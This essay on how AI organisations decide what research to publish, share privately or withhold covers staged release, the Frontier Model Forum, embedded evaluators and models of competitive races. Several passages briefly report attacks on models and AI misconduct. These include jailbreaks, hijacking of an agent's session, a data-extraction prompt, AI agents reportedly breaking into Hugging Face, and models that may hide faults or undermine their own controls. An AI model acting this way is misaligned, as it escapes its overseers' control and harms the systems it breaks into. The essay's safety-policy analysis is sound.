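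Before the board meets, researchers would fill in a questionnaire on how people could misuse their result, how it might affect competition between companies, and whether they could release only part of it. There is good evidence that checklists help surgeons avoid mistakes and fatal complications. But researchers can't tell whether a paper will intensify a race between companies in the way that surgeons can usually tell whether a step is complete. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge this, and that researchers who have already decided to publish may simply write down reasons for doing so.

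Their most original proposal would protect credit for researchers who withhold a discovery, since someone else may publish it first and get the prize, the job or the citations. In the seventeenth century Robert Hooke protected his claim to the law of springs by publishing it as an anagram, which he could later unscramble to prove he had known it. Similarly, researchers would put a dated paper in an encrypted private store with a short note explaining why they had withheld it. They would publish it when another team published something sufficiently similar, or after a fixed period if they chose to.

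This would weaken one selfish reason to publish early, but the two teams would still have to share the attention. Someone would also have to decide what counts as similar enough. The withheld paper may also contain more than the rival's. If one team publishes a rough idea and the other responds with a complete method, the rule will have led to a much larger disclosure than the first.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to reach people outside the big laboratories with *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Its six recommendations cover researchers, their managers, and the conferences and journals that publish their work. Researchers should explain the likely consequences of their work and report how much computing power it took, which helps others estimate who could copy it. Managers should discuss those consequences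 when a project begins, because changing a plan is easier than withholding a finished paper. Managers should also praise people who find problems, because those people risk delaying their own work and losing credit for it.

Partnership on AI recommended that conferences separate two jobs. Ordinary reviewers would check whether a paper discussed its consequences thoroughly enough, with more expected of a major breakthrough than of a small improvement. A different process would decide whether the paper was too dangerous to publish. Conferences had already begun to move in this direction. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked for statements about broader impact in 2020 and introduced a checklist in 2021. Neither measure required companies to submit results they withheld, and companies rarely disclosed how their internal reviews worked.

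A careful organisation can also lose out if others don't follow the same rules. Partnership on AI describes a case in which one organisation delays a release to work on safeguards and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without them. It also warns that a company can adopt a very restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property while claiming to act responsibly.

### The staged release of GPT-2

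Researchers can release weaker versions of their work before stronger ones, commit to a release date in advance, or wait until somebody else is about to publish. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it published a paper about the model and released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion, and the training data. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the largest in November, about nine months after the announcement.

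OpenAI and its partners used the time to study the risks. Researchers at Cornell University found that people often considered the model's articles credible, and a team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of anyone misusing the versions already available.

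It is hard to draw conclusions from this. The delay may have given people time to prepare, GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or propagandists may have used it without anyone noticing. OpenAI had not released a similar model immediately, so there was no comparison. The delay was also shorter in practice than it looks, because the students at Brown University released their copy in August. OpenAI did at least show that a laboratory could release a model in stages and learn something between them. But staging would have done much less to contain a new idea than a trained model, because people can understand an idea as soon as they read about it.

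### When any group can publish

The Brown students' copy points to a problem that no single organisation's rules can solve. Suppose several groups have each found the same harmful result, and each, judging independently and in good faith, has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. With five groups, the chance that all judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten groups, it is 65%.

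This is the unilateralist's curse, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues analysed in a 2016 paper that Wasil and colleagues draw on. It can happen even if no group is reckless, because the group most optimistic about the result decides for everyone, and the chance that at least one group is too optimistic rises with the number of groups.

A shared rule could make the groups decide together. The table shows how this would work for five groups if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless result to be dangerous.

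| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful result | Chance of withholding a harmless result |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote does well at both blocking harmful results and letting useful ones through. If everyone has to agree, the groups almost never publish anything harmful, but they often suppress something useful. Conjecture's requirement that every member of a project approve its publication has the same weakness, which gets worse as a project grows. There is still some reason to prefer withholding too much, because, as Wasil and colleagues point out, an organisation can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one.

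Groups can only vote on whether to publish if they know about one another, and a group that asks whether anyone else has found a way to halve training time has already revealed that one may exist. Groups could instead follow a rule that needs no contact, in which a group that wants to publish a result first considers whether others have probably found it too. If they have, and none of them has published it, the group should consider whether the others saw a danger that it missed.

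The figures of 41% and 65% hold only if the groups' mistakes are independent, but researchers read the same papers and talk to one another. If ten groups all relied on the same argument, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of publication would return to 10%. A common questionnaire could therefore reduce the risk by making the groups more likely to agree, even if it didn't improve anyone's judgement. But if it left out an important danger, each group would be more likely to make the same mistake.

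The groups may also differ greatly in how careful they are. Suppose nine of the ten have only a 2% chance of wrongly publishing, and the tenth has an 80% chance. The average is still about 10%, but the chance that at least one publishes rises from 65% to 83%. If the nine careful groups adopted a rule that prevented all their mistakes, that chance would fall only to 80%. Shared rules therefore do little good unless the least careful groups accept them.

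### The argument for and against silence

Some researchers think alignment researchers should publish almost nothing. Leake (2024), a co-founder of the theoretical alignment research group Orthogonal, argues in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* that they should discuss ideas about AI only in private, with alignment researchers they trust.

Leake believes that a powerful AI system is much easier to build than a safe one. A small mistake can turn a safe design into an unsafe one, so very few findings help safety alone. Far more people are trying to build powerful systems than safe ones, and they have more money. Leake also suspects that alignment researchers gain less from reading other people's ideas, because they have to think more carefully about their subject and so already have more of the ideas they need. Leake judges a finding by whether it helps alignment more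 than capabilities, and thinks the answer is nearly always no.

The larger number of capabilities researchers doesn't by itself support this conclusion. If a finding saves both fields the same total amount of work, the smaller field advances further. If it saves every researcher a week, both fields advance by about a week. Leake would have to show that most findings save a capabilities researcher more time than they save an alignment researcher. That may be true of some work on making models more helpful, but Leake gives no measurements showing it is true in general.

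Other researchers replied that it is quite hard to speed up AI by accident. Capabilities researchers already have more ideas than they can test but don't know which ones work, and they tend to ignore a stranger's suggestion unless good experiments support it. If so, a speculative post is much less dangerous than a careful experiment, and a general ban on sharing ideas would suppress a lot of discussion to prevent very little harm.

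There was also no established way to share research privately in 2024. A researcher without trusted contacts could follow Leake's advice only by keeping quiet or working on something else. Established researchers would find the advice easier to follow than newcomers, who usually make trusted contacts by publishing.

Beren Millidge, another alignment researcher, had made the opposite case in 2023. He had once accepted the argument for secrecy but changed his mind after seeing how it worked in practice. His main objection was that secrecy cuts off feedback. People with an apparently dangerous idea often don't test it or search the literature properly, because that would mean doing capabilities research, so they go on believing the idea is new and powerful. Millidge wrote that he had often heard about such ideas and, when someone finally explained them to him, recognised techniques that had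 been public for years and had worked only sometimes.

He also thought secrecy distorts relations between people. A researcher who claims to have a dangerous idea appears clever and responsible, and nobody can disprove the claim without seeing the idea. Inside an organisation, senior people usually know more secrets and decide what counts as one, so access to them becomes a sign of rank. A leader can defend a bad decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share, and can keep employees from discussing it with each other. Conjecture's coordinator had much of this power, although the company tried to limit it by consulting outsiders and letting other executives judge him.

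Defenders of secrecy often suggest getting the missing feedback from a small circle of trusted experts. Millidge thought these experts would soon receive too many requests, and that most of the important ideas would come from people outside the circle. He argued that if later advances had been shared only with those who were machine learning experts in 2012, most of the people who have since contributed to the field would never have entered it.

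Millidge would allow an idea to be kept secret only if it meets four conditions. There should be strong evidence that it improves AI by more than a typical NeurIPS paper does. It should also work in practice on large systems, be unknown to other machine learning researchers, and have no particular value for safety.

These conditions would prevent most false alarms, but they are very demanding. A researcher would have to develop the idea and test it on a large scale before being allowed to keep it secret, and by then a whole team might know about it. The safety condition would also rule out withholding any dual-use result. RLHF would fail it, even though it helped to sell chatbots, and so would a method that made models both easier to correct and better at programming. Millidge's evidence is also incomplete, because he could assess only the secrets that people eventually told him, and the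 ones they kept may have been better.

### What MIRI's secrecy produced

MIRI is the best available test of these arguments because it kept a large research programme private and then reported how it had gone. In 2018, Soares wrote that none of those involved expected the research to die soon. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the organisation had made less concrete progress than expected and was looking for new approaches.

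The loss of funding MIRI had feared was not a serious problem by then. According to *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, a summary of the same update, MIRI's finances were good enough to skip that winter's fundraiser. The summary also lists the public research MIRI found most interesting that year. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing how an agent and its surroundings affect each other. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had written about infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true explanation may not be among the possibilities considered. Hubinger had published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Outsiders learned what the private programme had aimed to do and that it had failed, but little about what its researchers had tried, so another group could spend years on the same failed approaches.

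This fits Millidge's view fairly well. A small group worked with little outside criticism, expected a great deal and was disappointed. But ambitious research often fails in public too, and MIRI's leaders recognised the failure after about three years, so they could still judge their own work despite the secrecy. Soares was unsure why the programme had failed. He had said in 2018 that most outsiders would find it of no practical interest. If he was right, publishing it might not have attracted much useful criticism.

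One MIRI employee later compared the organisation's projects in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, stressing that this was a personal opinion. The employee considered MIRI's older theoretical work, much of it published, a clear success because other researchers had taken up many of its ideas. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The comparison is slightly unfair to private research, since other people can't take up ideas they have never seen, but it shows how much an organisation gives up if it keeps its work private and never reaches the point of wanting to release it.

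MIRI's experience gives Leake's position little support either. Its research programme largely failed, so it probably produced few ideas that would have helped capabilities researchers, and keeping them secret probably prevented little harm. AI advanced very quickly in those years anyway, through the gradient descent methods that MIRI had hoped to replace. MIRI could not have known this in 2018, and caution may have been reasonable if there was a real chance that its research would lead to something as powerful as probability theory. The promised gain in speed is easier to judge, and there is little evidence that MIRI achieved it.

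MIRI then became more open about its thinking. In 2021 and 2022 its leaders held long discussions with other researchers about the dangers of AI and published many of their arguments. MIRI changed its priorities in 2023. At the start of 2024 it said that policy and public communication would probably come ahead of research, and that its main aim would be an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

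MIRI turned to public advocacy because its leaders had come to think that alignment research, their own or anyone else's, was very unlikely to succeed in time. Some of them had also found GPT-4 more capable than they expected, and they were surprised by how seriously politicians and the public had begun to take the danger. MIRI did not blame secrecy for the change. In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone and no longer made it a priority to explain its work. Now that MIRI wants governments to stop AI development, it has to explain itself constantly. A policy of secrecy is therefore much less useful to it, except for any technical research it still thinks could help people build more powerful systems.

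## Sharing findings privately with other developers, governments and outside evaluators

An organisation can share a finding only with chosen recipients, instead of publishing it or keeping it secret. This selective sharing is most useful for dual-use results. Take the company whose new method makes its models both easier to correct and better at programming. It could give the method only to developers who are likely to work hard at making their own models safe. Their models would become safer, and a careless developer wouldn't progress any faster unless it found the method itself.

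Some findings don't need to be kept private. If a safety team publishes which kinds of training tend to produce deceptive models, even a careless developer may change its training, which would make everyone safer. Copies of a powerful model that nobody knows how to control do need to be restricted, because a careless developer could start using one.

### Choosing recipients and keeping the secret

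Someone has to decide which developers are careful. Outsiders can read a company's safety policy and look at its past conduct. A company that delayed a profitable release to fix a fault has given better evidence than one that only promised to, but even that company may behave differently under new managers or when it runs short of money. If careful developers receive valuable findings, every developer has a reason to appear careful, and the people judging them will often work for a competitor.

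Leaving out the careless developers also leaves their accident risk higher than it could be. Suppose the method halves the risk of a serious accident, from 1% to 0.5% at each of two careful developers and from 6% to 3% at a careless one. The careless developer's risk would fall by three percentage points, three times the combined reduction at the other two. Withholding the method from it would make sense only if the extra performance would add more than three percentage points to the overall risk, for example by making the careless developer's models more powerful or pushing its rivals to move faster.

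Secrets also get harder to keep as more organisations learn them. Suppose the company tells two rivals and a government institute, and 20 people at each need to know. If each of the 60 has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, as in Conjecture's calculation, the chance that nobody reveals it is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. But if the secret leaks after a year, the careful developers have still had a year's use of it.

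Recipients may also be easier to attack than the company that shared the findings. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to public AI models and used it to run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

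The hardest problem is that evidence of danger is often also evidence of capability, as with the details that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment of its research. Evaluators may need information to judge a model's risks that the company regards as crucial intellectual property. A person familiar with past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that this leads to disputes and redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

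### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, runs the main arrangement for sharing between rival developers. Its executive director listed six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All the members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

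Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards); news of attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and evidence that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or act dangerously on its own. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

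Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and creating training data to fix a known safety problem.

These terms work fairly well for a jailbreak. If Google tells Meta about a prompt that defeats both companies' safeguards, Meta can block it without learning much about how to build a better model. But the terms work badly for the method that improves both correction and programming, because a company that adopted it purely for safety would also get a model that programs better, and no rule about permitted uses could prevent that.

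By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged safety procedures, collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance and assemble test questions on biology and computer security, where a student and an attacker may ask the same question. In May it reported that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gave no example an outsider could check. It was still working to bring in other frontier developers and exploring how to share with governments.

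The full agreement isn't public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how members enforce it. It also suggests that company lawyers and press officers might let researchers share work on extreme risks with rivals even when they would block its publication, because private sharing would be less embarrassing. That could bring more safety research into use, though the public would hear less about the risks.

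The Forum wants to keep this sharing separate from compulsory incident reports to governments. If a company had to file an official report every time it told its rivals about a near miss, it would probably tell them less. But keeping the two separate means that six companies could know about a danger before any regulator did.

Companies can also have commercial reasons for these exchanges. The business blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, claims that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs that Chinese companies were training models on answers from the three companies' models. Preventing such training may keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it also protects the three companies' products.

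### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other already sold, which required them to share very little. They used special access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their results in August.

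Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 did well. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which avoided false answers but made the models less useful.

The arrangement avoided most of the usual difficulties. The models were already on sale, so the tests revealed little about either company's lead, and neither company had to explain how it trained them. But testing only released models couldn't reveal much about unreleased ones, which may be the most dangerous. Even this limited access required some trust. That summer, Anthropic separately cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its rules, which forbid using Claude to build competing products.

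### Testing by government institutes

Governments are less obviously competitors than other developers are. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Britain's equivalent, now called the AI Security Institute, also tests unreleased models. The companies sometimes provide versions without the usual safeguards, and the institutes report what they find.

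In September 2025, OpenAI reported that American government testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for its user. The testers could take control of the agent's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A private report suited this case because OpenAI could repair the product for everyone at once.

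Government testers may also know things about weapons they can't tell a company, so they can recognise dangerous answers that the company's staff would miss. Governments can prepare defences too, but one that learns a model is very good at breaking into computers may want to use it to do so. A company that counts governments as safe recipients is judging their intentions as well as their ability to keep secrets.

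US politicians were considering making testing compulsory. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) describes two proposals that OpenAI reportedly supported in September 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. Senators from both parties were also drafting a bill that would let the commerce secretary test models before release.

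### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders find many of the flaws in a developer's models. In 2023 a group of researchers, some of them at Google DeepMind, found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, sometimes began to print passages from its training data, including people's personal details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published in late November, after the 90 days that computer security researchers customarily allow for a fix.

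Private reporting works when a flaw affects one company's product and the company wants to hear about it. But a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and the person who found it may have no contact at most of them. Companies pay rewards for reports of certain flaws, but they often require the researcher to stay silent, and a researcher who tests a model without permission may lose access to it. In 2025 more than 30 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a standard reporting form, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a centre that would pass each report to every affected developer.

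Such a centre would hold details of many unrepaired flaws, so it would need very good security. It would still be useful to a student who finds a serious jailbreak and would otherwise have to choose between posting it online and writing to a dozen companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Reports and tests from outside reveal little about how a company trains its models or uses them internally. When Amodei called for slower development on 12 September 2026, his first proposal was that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day and spoke of "employee-like access". OpenAI was under pressure because in July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

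Anthropic's arrangement had begun by 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (how their parts fit together). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when they matter enough. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six learn.

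Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. It can't veto the evaluator METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what it removed.

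These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over this, and one of its sources said that Anthropic had become more flexible. Anthropic still gives other evaluators less favourable terms than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August Risk Report, needed permission to publish.

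OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to study the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

The fourth group, Apollo Research, will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo gave no starting date. OpenAI may withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide evidence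 merely because it looks bad.

Outside evaluators can see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

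Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents a casual remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI delay or block an inconvenient statement. Apollo can still tell readers that the company refused to confirm something.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more reluctant to share useful information with evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two groups that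 investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas both AI companies choose who reviews them. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which helps its independence, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, and an evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to offend it.

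Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for the public to be asked to trust an evaluator's private judgement. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. If the evidence stays private, other scientists can't develop rules for measuring this by debating it.

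METR's study of Anthropic's research supports her argument. Much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Readers of the published version can see METR's conclusion and a list of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but they can't tell whether they would have interpreted the evidence differently.

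Reviewers with private access can still correct a company's public account. METR read a private version of the August Risk Report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low. But METR also said, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this from the public version.

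### What competition law allows

Companies that warn each other about dangers are still competitors, and competition law limits what they may agree to do. In the United States, an agreement between rivals to produce less is among the clearest violations, and a good motive is seldom a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a society of engineers couldn't forbid its members to compete on price, even though the society argued that cheap work would endanger the public.

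Exchanging safety findings is much easier to defend under competition law than exchanging commercial plans. If three companies tell one another about a jailbreak, each can fix its model and go on competing. The legal risk grows if they also discuss prices, release dates or training plans, because those details could help them limit competition. The Frontier Model Forum designed its information-sharing system with competition law in mind, which is one reason it covers only narrow categories of information.

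An agreement that none of the three will train a larger model before June is very different, because a promise to wait together might count as restricting output, even though each company could decide to wait on its own. InfoCom reports that lawyers have warned of this. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, but Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, thought it unnecessary. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind, since Lehane was describing joint safety work without giving details. A law requiring every developer to wait would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

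Shared safety standards are harder to classify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The brokers' authority does answer to a government regulator. If the new body required an expensive test before release, the rule might prevent accidents, keep out smaller competitors, or both. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". He has a commercial interest in making that accusation, but he is right that it matters who writes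 the rules.

### Matching findings to recipients

An organisation can share the same finding in different forms with different recipients. For example, a government may need to see how a model carried out an attack, while the public may only need to know that the model could do it. The table gives a reasonable starting point for four common kinds of finding.

| Finding | Other developers | Governments and outside evaluators | The public |
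|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard that works and adds little capability | All of them, because careless developers need it most | Yes, so that they can test it independently | Yes, except for details that would help attackers or later models evade it |
| A flaw in many models | Every affected developer, early enough to prepare a fix | Yes, if the flaw is serious or has no good fix | Usually after a fix or a set delay, with more caution if people can download the models |
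| A dangerous-capability result | Enough to test their own models, without the method that produced the capability | In full where they can keep it secure, because they can check it and prepare defences | The conclusion and as much evidence as possible without giving instructions |
| A method that also raises capability | At most a few careful ones, because using it for safety also makes their models more powerful | Evaluators who need it to judge the developer's models, under strict confidentiality | Only if the likely safety benefit outweighs the faster progress |

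## What a frontier developer tells the public about its own systems

A company that shows outside evaluators everything must still decide what to tell the public. It can reveal or hide how capable its unreleased systems are, how dangerous it thinks its systems are, and what has gone wrong with them. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed something about all three in its second Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months the company's bioweapon filters had not covered the contractors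 who help train and test its models.

These three kinds of disclosure carry different risks. News of a more capable model may make rivals hurry. An estimate of danger is little help to rivals, though it may worry customers and attract regulators. News of a failure embarrasses the company and can point attackers to a weakness it hasn't yet repaired, but it also helps other developers see what to check. A good reason for withholding one of these may therefore not apply to the others.

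### Whether news of capability speeds up a race

The usual argument for hiding capability is that a company will cut its safety work to go faster if it learns that it is behind or only just ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

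A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8 scores 0.1, so it loses to a less capable team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.3. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works as intended, so in this case there is a 70% chance of disaster.

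The maximum, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution adds only 1 to its score, while skill can add up to 10. If µ is close to zero, skill adds almost nothing and the teams compete by taking risks.

Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

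Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. For each condition, they worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose everyone can see that one team leads another by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by dropping to just under 0.2. It would do so, because it places no value on a rival's success and would rather have a nearly 20% chance of its own. The leader therefore has to go down to 0.3, where the other team could win only by abandoning all precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could stay at 0.6. The other team could still win by dropping to 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it values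 a 30% chance of its own success the same as a 60% chance of the rival's.

If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the least care over safety because they expect to be behind. If they know nothing, they all choose the same safety level. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams when µ is 1.5, calculated from the formulas.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
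|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% | 16% |

The paper's best-known result is that the first condition is always the safest. But a company can't create that condition by keeping quiet, because it will still test its own models. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is much harder to believe of a company that measures every new model on dozens of tests.

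A company deciding whether to announce a capability is choosing between the last two columns. Secrecy is slightly safer there when enmity is high. Openness is safer when enmity is low, because a team with modest capability may take unnecessary risks if it doesn't know it is well ahead. The benefit of secrecy can be much larger when skill matters more. With µ at 5 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is about 5% if each team knows only its own capability and 19% if the teams also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need to agree on a slower pace.

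Emery-Xu, Park and Trager questioned the model's assumptions that the team with the highest score is certain to win and that only the winner can cause a disaster. They noticed that leading AI companies published their capabilities and still spent a good deal on safety, which the model doesn't predict. In their own version, luck also affects who wins. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a team's chances too little to justify the risk of an accident, so even teams that know they are equally capable stay careful. As luck matters less, the most dangerous condition is at first the one where each team knows only its own capability. Public knowledge of every team's capability becomes the most dangerous condition only when a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

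They also found that risk rises if losing teams can cause accidents too, because each team then gets less of the benefit of its own caution and so takes less care. They advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

In late 2026 the top AI companies were still overtaking one another, which suggests that small advantages had not yet given any of them a lasting lead. That would favour openness in this second model. This could change if AI systems took over most AI research, because a company with slightly better systems might then improve them faster and pull away. The case for hiding capability would then be stronger, but outsiders would also have the most reason to want to know about it.

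### The case against building powerful AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness would make the race worse. His April 2025 piece for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, explains why he changed his mind. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task.

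Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Meanwhile, the companies would use the AGI to build better systems. Perhaps a few dozen people would have to work out whether it was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

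Kokotajlo thought such a group would probably make a catastrophic mistake. Some faults in a powerful AI system would lead it to hide them, and a few hurried people could easily miss one. Even if the group made no mistake and the system obeyed them perfectly, they would have more power over everyone else than any group before them. He had once hoped to avoid this danger by making sure good people built AGI first, but he came to think good people would be tempted too.

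He also stopped believing that secrecy would slow the race, because rivals were already moving about as fast as they could. He expected the Chinese government to learn of an American AGI project through spying, even if the American public did not know about it. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress, but Soviet spies found out about it.

That argument is good when applied to a government with skilled spies. It is weaker for a smaller American company or a developer that gives its models away, because either might learn from an announcement that something is possible and change its plans. Kokotajlo accepts that disclosure would inform some dangerous people sooner, but he thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate how much this matters.

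Kokotajlo proposed a compromise in which the public knows what the best systems can do, while terrorists still can't get copies of them. Once its models reached a certain score on agreed tests, a company would publish its best internal results. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to any model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. He thought this could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for faults. He was less sure of these policies than of the problem.

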